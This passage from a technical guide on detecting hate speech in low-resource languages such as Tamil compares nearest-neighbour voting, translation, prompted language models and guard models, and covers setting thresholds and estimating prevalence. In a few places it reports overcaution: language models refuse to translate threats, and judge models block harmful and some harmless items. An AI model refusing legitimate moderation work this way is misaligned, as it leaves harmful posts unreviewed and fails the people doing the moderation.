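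Plain kNN adds other faults. It gives each neighbour a vote even when none is a sensible comparison. It can't learn that "shame on him" should outweigh the rest of a sentence. One mislabelled post can affect every query that resembles it, whereas in a trained classifier many other examples dilute its influence.

A team can measure the difference by training an ordinary classifier on the same English posts used in the index and running both systems on the same test sentences. Suppose the two disagree on 25 of 100 pieces of counter-speech, and kNN wrongly flags 20 of those 25. If each system were equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, a split that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the extra errors would very probably come from the voting. Where both systems make the same error, the team needs better labels or a better test of the policy, whichever system the platform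 uses.

### Can learned weighting or local examples repair them?

kNN+ was designed to override misleading neighbours, and in the Turkish example it did separate flagged neighbours from neutral ones. *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* reports only that example and overall F1 scores, with no tests of counter-speech, reclaimed words or harmless swearing. The English argument experiments make it plausible that kNN+ can learn to override misleading neighbours, since fine-tuning nearly eliminated wrong-side results there, but that training used up to 31,800 examples built for the purpose. A model trained on a few hundred Tamil posts chosen for other reasons may not learn the same distinction.

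Errors on harmless exclamations are the easiest to fix by adding local examples to the index, because the phrase is distinctive and nearly always has the same label. None of the 276 Italian test tweets with *porca p\*\*\*\*\*a* was misogynistic. Nozza's result with 1% of the local data is encouraging, but she added the tweets to a classifier's training data, not to an index, and didn't report how many of the interjection errors disappeared.

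False alarms on counter-speech are much harder to fix by adding examples. Suppose the team adds five Tamil threats against a caste and five condemnations of those threats. If the encoder can't distinguish the two, any post on the subject will retrieve all ten and get a tied vote. Adding more condemnations would stop the false alarms, but real threats would then go unflagged. The encoder or the model that weighs the neighbours has to learn the difference before more examples can help.

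Even thousands of local labels may not be enough if they are the wrong kind. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on nearly 44,000 labelled posts, with up to 5,000 from each dataset. F1 for one model, Sealion, rose from 58 to 74 in Tagalog, while another, Ministral, fell from 67 to 56 in Indonesian. Scores on counter-speech improved in several languages but often stayed below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The researchers blame the training data, which has plenty of overt hate but little counter-speech.

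On machine-written test sentences, the same models seemed to improve far more, often reaching 0.7 to 0.9 on counter-speech and implicit hate. Those sentences are weaker evidence, because native speakers who checked a sample judged that only 47% of the Indonesian sentences and 61% of the Tagalog ones did what the test required. To check whether its own repair worked, a team should have native speakers write the test sentences and keep them out of both the index and the training data.

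## Translating first or asking a language model

A team with few Tamil labels has two main alternatives to searching an English index. It can translate each Tamil post into English and run an English classifier on the translation, or it can give a language model the post and the platform's rule and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Both methods can run without Tamil labels, but the team still needs some to measure how well they work.

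### Translation in 17 languages

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Bell and colleagues from Meta and two universities compared translating posts before classifying them with classifying them in their original language. They tested 27 pipelines, each a classifier with or without a translator in front of it, on human-written posts and comments in 17 languages. The translators were NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and four language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model fine-tuned for translation.

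Most of the classifiers were encoders that other developers had fine-tuned. Some were trained on other posts from the same dataset as the test posts ("matching data" in the table). Others were trained on different data, which is the usual situation in a low-resource language. For each language, the table gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind and the number of documents in a large collection of web text, as a rough measure of the language's resources.

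| Language | Web documents (millions) | Direct, other data | Direct, matching data | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
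| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, and classifiers trained on matching data in 3 of 7. The evidence for translation is good in the ten languages with the most web text. Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in nine of those ten, and in Ukrainian it raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.85.

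The results for the other languages are much harder to interpret. In the six languages from Hindi to Kannada, both methods score below 0.5, so they rank harmful comments worse than random guessing would. Four of translation's 13 wins are in these languages, including Tamil, where it scores 0.44 against 0.42 for direct classification. Five of the six languages have test sets of more than 5,000 comments, so chance is an unlikely explanation for such low scores. Those five also come from a single dataset, which makes an error in the labels or the processing plausible. If the labels were swapped, the true Tamil scores would be 0.58 for direct classification and 0.56 for translation, though other pipelines might then have scored best. The paper doesn't discuss these scores.

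The Amharic score of 0.99, by contrast, looks suspiciously high. Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages, and the pipeline that produced the score used translations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model. The paper doesn't explain this result either, so a team working on Tamil or Amharic can't rely on these figures, whether high or low.

The comparison also favoured translation because there were more translation-based options to choose from. Five translators and four classifiers that supported English gave up to 20 combinations, while most languages had only a few direct classifiers. Bell and colleagues picked the best option of each kind after seeing the test results. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they again chose the best translator for each language.

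Translation helped less for languages with less web text, whichever of the four translators was used, and it helped more when the translations were better. The six languages with scores below 0.5 are all near the bottom of this trend, so its exact slope is uncertain. The direction is believable, though, because a poor translator can hardly help a classifier. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. They also caution against drawing conclusions about any single language, because the datasets come from different sites and use different definitions.

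### Insults lost or added in translation

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the translation has fewer toxic items than the original, from added toxicity, where it has more. Its developers concentrate on added toxicity because users of translations object to it more. A platform has to worry about both, since deleted toxicity causes it to miss harmful content and added toxicity causes false alarms.

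The Hausa word *aboki* could cause a miss, because if the translator writes "friend" where the writer meant an insult, the English classifier has nothing to detect. The Italian exclamation about a pig could cause a false alarm if it is translated word for word. A good translator can write "bloody hell" instead and avoid the confusion that Nozza found in models trained on other languages, which is one of the most common errors in cross-lingual transfer.

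Hostility that depends on shared knowledge is harder to preserve in translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for keeping harmful expressions intact when translating Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore, with people checking the output. The paper still lists implicit and context-dependent toxicity as a problem, because translation may lose it. Even when a caste-based Tamil insult is translated accurately, an English classifier could miss it if it has never learned that the name used in the insult refers to a group.

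Standard translation quality scores may not reveal these losses, since one wrong word in a long post barely changes the score. A better check is to translate 100 harmful Tamil posts and ask native speakers whether each English version still breaks the rule. If 20 no longer do, the classifier can catch at most about 80% of such posts for the right reason. Translating 100 harmless posts that contain swear words would also show how many become abusive.

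A language model used as a translator may refuse to translate a threat, because developers train many models to avoid producing harmful text. The English classifier then scores the harmless refusal instead of the post, and the threat stays online. This is most likely to happen with the most harmful posts.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation data reduced its refusals in every language Bell and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned model translated every sampled post that the original model had apparently refused. The original refusal counts are rough, since human checkers confirmed only 40% of the Arabic cases as refusals. Fine-tuning raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly the well-resourced ones, but sometimes made detection worse in poorly resourced ones. A dedicated translation model such as NLLB lacks Llama's safety training and is the simpler choice if it covers the language well.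 The team should record refusals separately and send those posts to a person, whichever translator it uses.

### Asking without examples

Before people commonly prompted language models to classify posts, some researchers used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) had a model judge whether the statement "This text is hate speech" followed from a post. With few local labels, this beat fine-tuning on those labels alone. Röttger and colleagues had fine-tuned on English hate speech first, and the inference method reached similar scores only when its model was also fine-tuned on English hate speech. A customised version did better only where the English data didn't match the kind of posts in the test.

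Zero-shot prompting is a more flexible version of the same idea. The prompt contains the rule, the post and a request to answer with one label, but no labelled examples. The Twitter audit in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* included GPT-5.1 prompted this way.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 from Ng and colleagues' functional tests. The last row gives Gemma's scores after fine-tuning on labelled posts from the region.

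| Model | Tamil | Malay | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| Gemini | 81.1 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemma | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek | 68.0 | 76.4 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen | 58.3 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 |

In Tamil, o3 scores 28 points higher than Qwen, while o3's scores vary by only 9 points across the four languages. Without any training examples, o3 also beats the fine-tuned Gemma in every language except Thai. These models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the differences.

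Small models can make prompting look worse than it is. Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge posts in the original language and in English translation. Translating first gave higher accuracy in six of the seven languages with the least web text. Replacing Llama with an ordinary English classifier also gave higher accuracy in six of the seven. These languages are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5, so the test data may be at fault here too.

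Other evidence supports translating first. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of Urdu, cites 2024 research that found prompting a language model worked better on English translations than on the original posts in three low-resource South Asian languages.

Stronger models seem to need translation less. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on chatbot requests, about half of them harmful, in ten African languages. A language model had written the requests in English, and native speakers checked the translations into their own languages. A model's score on the English versions therefore shows how well it could do with a perfect translation. Most models did better in English, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages. The other commercial models generally missed few harmful requests and flagged few harmless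 ones. The best open model, which its developers had adapted to African languages, averaged an F1 of 90.6 out of 100.

Those scores probably overstate how well the models would handle posts. The harmful requests were meant to be "highly dangerous or illegal", which makes them easier to recognise than a coded insult. A platform that deletes threats but only demotes insults also needs to know the type of harm, and when models had to name it from a list of ten, the best scores stayed below 60.

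Language models can also block the text they are supposed to judge. Azime and colleagues asked three models to assess chatbots' responses to these requests. When the request was harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgement in 36% of cases in African languages and 5% in English. Claude Fable 5 returned none in 71% of cases in African languages and 63% in English, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost always answered. Treating a blocked reply as a flag would be a mistake, because Claude also blocked 11% of the harmless cases in African languages and 3% in English. Before choosing a model, a team should measure how often each one blocks the team's own posts in each language.

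### Written rules or examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means adding labelled examples to the prompt. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it on hate speech in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu typed in Latin letters. The examples raised the F1 of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 0.56 to 0.67.

The system can also use the same search as kNN to find the examples in an index that are most similar to each post. A language model then uses these neighbours to classify the post, instead of taking a vote among them. The model can detect that a Tamil post condemns a threat even if all the post's neighbours are threats. Unlike kNN+, it also receives the neighbours' labels when it classifies the post.

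*AHA-Memes* (2026) tested adding retrieved examples to prompts for detecting hateful Arabic memes. With five examples, the macro F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, rose from 0.643 to 0.708. Its recall on hateful memes rose from 0.318 to 0.454, so it still missed more than half of them. A single example gave worse results than none, and fine-tuning worked better than any of the prompts. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that retrieved examples consistently worked better than random ones, and that adding more random examples often lowered the scores.

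*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* directly compares rules with examples, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers tested the same models with two kinds of prompt. One contained Bluesky's label definitions, the reasons for its policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. The other contained ten examples of each type of violation and ten safe posts. These results are for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with "typical" examples, the ones closest to the average embedding for their label.

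| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

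Rules and examples give similar F1 scores, but examples make two of the three models flag far more posts, so those two catch more harm and raise more false alarms. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so an F1 of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The lead of all these models over Bluesky's own system is still fairly convincing, but small differences between the models are not.

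Detailed rules helped mainly by preventing false alarms. With label definitions alone, the models flagged many more posts than the human annotators, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged. A prompt for Tamil posts should therefore include exceptions, such as allowing posts that quote a threat to condemn it, as well as the prohibition.

Retrieved examples did much worse than typical ones on Bluesky, because the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". This seems to contradict the two studies in which retrieval helped, but the way the researchers chose the examples may explain the difference. For each post, they retrieved the ten most similar violations of each of nine types, but they took the safe examples from a separate collection of posts by news outlets, universities and similar organisations. A crude but harmless joke would have had up to 90 similar posts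 labelled as violations and few or no similar ones labelled safe. A team that retrieves Tamil or English examples should search for similar harmless posts too. The main results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show whether rules or examples work better in Tamil.

### Guard models in different languages

A team with no labels can use a guard model without further training, but most guard models judge conversations with chatbots, and their definitions of harm may not match a platform's rules. Their performance also varies by language. The table compares PolyGuard with a multilingual classifier fine-tuned to detect toxicity, on the same deliberately hard test cases that Sabadin and colleagues used for Qwen3Guard.

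| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 1% | 52% | 42% |
| Spanish | 64% | 4% | 56% | 29% |
| Mandarin | 61% | 6% | 62% | 19% |
| German | 65% | 6% | 52% | 40% |
| Arabic | 69% | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57% | 40% | 58% | 19% |

PolyGuard misses almost no hate in English, but it also flags most harmless sentences. It makes both kinds of error more often in Arabic. In English, PolyGuard has an AUC of 0.87, while the ordinary classifier does barely better than chance, at 0.52. In romanised Hindi, the ordinary classifier does better, with an AUC of 0.64 against PolyGuard's 0.54, so a team can't choose between models by their English scores.

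More recent guard models are also uneven across languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports tests of a small guard model on a benchmark of 29,053 chatbot responses in 17 languages, 16.6% of them harmful. The model wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless responses (about 6%) and missed 360 harmful ones (about 7%). The miss rate was 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The model may do worse on new text, because its developers had created extra training data based on its errors on this benchmark.

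Training data can make a guard model miss harmful content or flag harmless content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that training on English alone made the model miss harmful requests in other languages. Adding translations of only the harmful examples then taught it to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today." The solution was to include both harmful and harmless examples in every language. A team that collects only hateful posts in Tamil could cause the same fault.

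A weak model can also have high precision. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guard models kept high precision in other languages only by flagging very little, so their recall fell sharply while their accuracy stayed high.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 guard models and language models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, with 100 as a perfect score. On general harmful requests, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. Llama Guard 4's score fell from 92.6 to 84.6, and GPT-4o's from 94.9 to 92.3.

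Translation would not fix all the errors in that test. On one part, made up of requests to create content about things people should not do in a particular country, GPT-4o scored only 65.2 on the English versions and 59.7 on the local-language ones. Part of the drop from 94.9 may come from a lower share of harmful requests, which lowers this measure. But the model probably also lacked local knowledge that an accurate translation would not supply.

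General-purpose language models did better than guard models in the African tests. Nearly half the guard models had an F1 of 0.53 or less, where random guessing would score about 0.50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models mostly flagged too much. On Bluesky, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 under its own policy and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Under its own policy, Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the posts by news outlets and similar organisations, none of which the annotators considered harmful.

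A small classifier trained for the target languages can compete with much larger models. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder for African languages, and its scores were competitive with those of some guard models about 30 times its size. Its training and test requests came from the same language model, which probably helped. For Roman Urdu, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared zero-shot prompting with fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of weights. Fine-tuning improved all six models, and the best reached an F1 of 0.94.

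### Choosing a method

Cost rules out some methods for classifying every post. With the full written rules, labelling the 4,000 Bluesky posts cost up to $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or about 1.2 and 1.6 cents per post. At those rates, a million posts would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000. Many of the posts included images, so plain text would be cheaper. Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full rules, so a million posts a day would need about 15 copies running nonstop. With examples in the prompt, it processed only about 10 a minute, so the same volume would need about 70 copies. A platform could reduce the cost by using a small classifier for most posts and a language model only when the classifier's confidence is low.

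The methods also give reviewers different kinds of explanation. A translation lets someone who doesn't read Tamil inspect the post, but it may hide the word that matters. A language model can cite the rule it applied. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that two models cited similar rules when they gave the same label and different rules when they disagreed. Human annotators often disagreed about which model had the better argument, so a reviewer can check a citation but can't rely on it to settle the case. Retrieved examples show earlier decisions, which may be more useful to a platform that has to treat similar posts alike.

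The table assumes that the team has a test set that native speakers labelled.

| Local training labels | Translation quality | Try first | Cost per post | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | Most insults survive | Translation and an English classifier | Low if the platform runs its own translator | The English text |
| None or almost none | Many insults disappear | A strong language model with written rules | High | The rule it cites |
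| A few hundred | Any | An encoder fine-tuned on English, then on local labels | Very low | Very little |
| A few hundred, and reviewers need earlier decisions | Any, if the encoder passes the four tests | A language model with retrieved examples of both labels | Highest | Similar posts and their labels |
| Thousands | Any | A classifier fine-tuned on local labels | Very low | Very little |
| Any | Any, if every method fails on the test set | Human review, and more labels | Highest | The reviewer's reasons |

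Plain kNN and kNN+ are missing from the "try first" column because none of the experiments described here compares them directly with translation or a prompted language model in a low-resource language. The closest overlap is a collection of Wikipedia comments in Spanish, Italian and Turkish. Sarwar and colleagues reported F1 for kNN+ on comments from this collection, while Bell and colleagues reported AUC for translation, so the scores aren't comparable. The prompting experiments retrieve neighbours but don't use a neighbour vote to classify.

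A team can make the comparison itself with the 600 test posts from the earlier budget. At the Bluesky prices, running a language model on them would cost less than $10. The team should run plain kNN on the original Tamil posts and again on their English translations, which would let it use an encoder that is good at English. It should also run a language model with and without the ten neighbours that kNN uses. If the language model does much better with the neighbours than kNN's vote does, the neighbours are useful but voting is the wrong way to use them. If it does equally well without them, the platform doesn't need the index to classify posts.

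## Setting the threshold and measuring accuracy

Most of the methods described so far give each post a score, so the team has to choose a threshold. A threshold tuned on English can fail on Tamil even if the classifier ranks Tamil posts as well as English ones, because the Tamil scores may all be lower.

### The same ranking at lower scores

Suppose a classifier scores ten English posts and their Tamil translations.

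| | English scores | Tamil scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.71, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45, 0.33 |
| Harmless posts | 0.62, 0.42, 0.30, 0.21, 0.12 | 0.38, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.05 |

In both languages, the harmful post scores higher than the harmless one in 24 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. A threshold of 0.60 catches four of the five harmful English posts, with one false alarm. In Tamil, the same threshold catches only one harmful post, with no false alarms. Lowering the Tamil threshold to 0.35 catches four harmful posts with one false alarm, the same as in English.

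This fault is much easier to repair than a poor ranking, such as the one Sabadin and colleagues found in Arabic. A team should therefore calculate AUC on its Tamil posts before adjusting anything. Plain kNN is also harder to adjust than most classifiers, because with ten neighbours it has only eleven possible scores, so the threshold can move only a whole vote at a time.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in three open language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study tested prompts to language models, not social media posts, in 23 languages. These included six that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's web archive: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

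While a language model processes a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten well-resourced languages (μ₁) and for harmless prompts in the same languages (μ₀). They used the direction from one average to the other as a scale of harmfulness. A prompt with activations h gets the score s:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

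s = h · v

These scores separated harmful from harmless prompts far better than chance in every language, and AUC was above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in the six low-resource languages, so thresholds chosen on well-resourced languages often worked badly there, especially for Qwen and Llama.

To reset the threshold, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the target language and picked the threshold that gave the highest F1. They fixed it before scoring the test prompts. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each kind often improved F1. Keeping the original scale and moving the threshold usually worked better than building a new scale from the same few examples.

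The test was easier than moderation because Google Translate produced the non-English prompts and the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easier to tell from dangerous requests than a condemnation is from a threat. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, edited or written. Gemma's best classifiers averaged 90% or more across the harmful and harmless classes, while Llama's best reached 71% on the Indonesian set. The experiments are good evidence that scores can shift while the ranking stays the same, but a team shouldn't expect two Tamil posts to be enough to set its threshold.

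### How many labels a threshold needs

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed threshold in 51 languages, using three commercial services that choose an answer from a list and give its probability. The task was to recognise what somebody wants a voice assistant to do, so these results aren't about harmful posts either.

OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time in three languages, but it assigned its answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. A threshold of 0.9 would accept only the English answer and send the other two to a person. Across 1,000 requests, the service handled 59% automatically in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. A standard check of whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right did not reveal this gap, because every language scored within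 1.8 points of English.

Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for errors in at most 5% of the requests handled automatically. With 500 labels per language, error rates were close to the target on average, but about half of the thresholds led to error rates above it on new requests. Separate thresholds also did not ensure equal service, because the share of requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English than the average for the other languages.

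A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample can be expected to miss it about half the time. Suppose a team has 200 harmless Tamil posts and wants a false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts flagged) of at most 5%. If it sets the threshold so that exactly 10 of the 200 are flagged, the true rate will be above 5% about half the time. If only 4 are flagged, the true rate will be above 5% less than 3% of the time.

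Yao and colleagues tried a similarly cautious method, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that it meets the target. With 83 labels, the method almost never found an acceptable threshold. With 300, it found one in 63% and 55% of cases on two of the services, but in only 11% on gpt-6-luna. Guaranteeing an error rate with this kind of confidence therefore takes hundreds of labelled examples, even though a handful can correct a large shift in scores.

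A team can set a Tamil threshold as follows.

1. Label 200 random Tamil posts and remove the few harmful ones. At the earlier rate of $0.10 a judgement, with three judgements per post, this costs $60.
2. Set aside as many known harmful posts as possible. None of these posts may be in the training data or the index, where a post would retrieve itself as its nearest neighbour.
3. Score them all with the finished system and calculate AUC. If it is near 0.5, stop, because the classifier can't rank the posts.
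4. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate and set the threshold from the harmless posts, with a safety margin.
5. Measure recall on the harmful posts at that threshold.
6. Freeze the threshold and run the system once on a separate test set.

This procedure limits false alarms, whereas Aziz and colleagues maximised F1. About half of their prompts were harmful, and a threshold that maximises F1 on such a mixture will usually be far too low for a platform where harmful posts are rare.

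### How prevalence changes precision

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are harmful. Together with recall and the false-positive rate, it determines precision:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The lowest prevalence, 0.29%, is the average share of hateful tweets across eight languages in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

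| Prevalence | Harmful posts in 100,000 | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 15% | 15,000 | 12,000 | 4,250 | 74% | 0.77 |
| 0.29% | 290 | 232 | 4,986 | 4% | 0.08 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its precision falls sharply because there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake. The first two rows match the prevalence in the two kNN+ test sets. An F1 score from either set is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform on a platform, even ignoring the error bars.

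The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every set of posts, but they may vary. Researchers often collect harmless test posts with keyword searches, so these posts contain more slurs and swear words than ordinary ones and cause more false alarms. Hateful posts found by keyword are also likely to be more explicit than average, which makes recall look better than it is.

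If 0.29% of posts are harmful and the classifier catches 80% of them, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.23% for half of the flagged posts to be harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a team would need to test about 1,300 random harmless posts without a false alarm.

Unlabelled posts give an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the system flags 0.5% of 100,000 random Tamil posts, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.5%, even if every flag is wrong. This check needs no labels and lets a team rule out thresholds that flag far too many posts, but the team still needs known harmful posts to measure recall.

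### Finding enough harmful posts

At a prevalence of 0.29%, 1,000 random posts contain about three hateful ones. If the classifier catches all three, its true recall could still be below 40%. Finding 100 hateful posts would take about 34,500 random posts, far more than the earlier $1,200 budget could cover.

Suppose a team has a million Tamil posts. It can reduce the labelling work with stratified sampling. The team divides the posts into groups, called strata, by classifier score, and labels a larger share of the posts in the high-scoring groups.

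| Classifier score | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among labelled | Posts each label represents | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 75 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 500 | 5 | 180 | 900 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 81 | – | 2,900 |

The labels cost $840. A random sample of the same size would contain about eight hateful posts instead of 81.

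Because the team deliberately labelled more high-scoring posts, it has to reweight the results. With N as the number of posts in a stratum, n as the number labelled and h as the number found hateful, the estimate is:

hateful posts = Σ N × h / n

If the system flags the top 1%, its estimated recall is 1,500 / 2,900, or 52%. Without reweighting, recall would appear to be 75 / 81, or 93%.

The weak point of this estimate is the single hateful post in the bottom group, which stands for 500 others. Chance variation in that group alone could plausibly put recall anywhere from 29% to 62%. Labelling more low-scoring posts would narrow the range. If the classifier ranks Tamil posts badly, the estimate is still unbiased, but the range will be wider because more of the hateful posts will be in the bottom group.

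*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested this approach in simulations and found it an efficient way to estimate recall, then applied it to part of Reddit. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Instead of dividing content into groups, it gives each item its own chance of selection, based on its views C and risk score s:

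weight = C × (s + ε)

The small number ε ensures that even items with very low scores can enter the sample. An item's chance of selection in each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total of all weights. With Y as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violating content is:

Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Dividing by p means that an item twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much. The risk score is used only for sampling, not as a label. Pinterest measures views because a post that thousands see does more harm than one that nobody sees. Its figure therefore isn't comparable with a share of posts.

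*Calibrate-Extrapolate* analyses ways of estimating prevalence with classifiers and sets out what has to stay stable when an estimate moves from one dataset to another. The relation between score and harm may not stay stable between English and Tamil, so a team can't reduce labelling by assuming that a given score means the same chance of harm in every language.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If annotators recognise a share r of harmful posts and wrongly mark a share f of harmless ones, the prevalence they measure is:

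measured prevalence = r × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose r is 90%, f is only 0.1% and the true prevalence is 0.29%. The measured prevalence is then 0.36%, and more than a quarter of the posts labelled hateful are harmless. Dobi and colleagues give a correction, (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f), but it requires a good estimate of f. To show that f is below 0.1%, annotators would have to label about 3,000 harmless posts without a mistake, so a small team would do better to recheck every post that anybody marks as hateful. In the Twitter audit, the lead researcher did this for all 540,000 tweets. Rechecking removes false positives but can't recover hate that every annotator missed.

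Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples and checks the model against the majority vote of three people. A platform that does the same in Tamil should measure the model's errors on Tamil posts, not English ones.

### The quality of multilingual benchmarks

A team without money for its own test set may turn to a published benchmark. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), published in September in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. It scores each from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The benchmarks include hate-speech datasets, but many test chatbots. These are some of the averages for the 27 safety benchmarks.

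| Quality | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Reporting results by language | 1.44 |
| Native instead of translated text | 1.07 |
| Measuring false positives | 0.93 |
| Harm categories from the local context | 0.81 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 |

Only seven of the 27 focus on low-resource languages, and 18 don't adequately cover dialects or language mixing. Five measure false positives systematically, so a model that flags almost everything in Bengali could score well on most of the others.

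The average score for reporting results by language is misleadingly low, because the seven benchmarks that scored 0 each cover only one language. Every multilingual safety benchmark in the review gives at least some results by language, though Mustafa and Wu say that few analyse the differences.

Those differences can be extreme. On RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 79 out of 100 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil. The average, about 41, would misrepresent both languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe building the benchmark by expanding real web content with the help of language models, labelling it by majority vote among language models under human supervision, and translating it while trying to preserve its toxicity. RabakBench shares the highest score in the review, 14 out of 18, but it still relies on translation.

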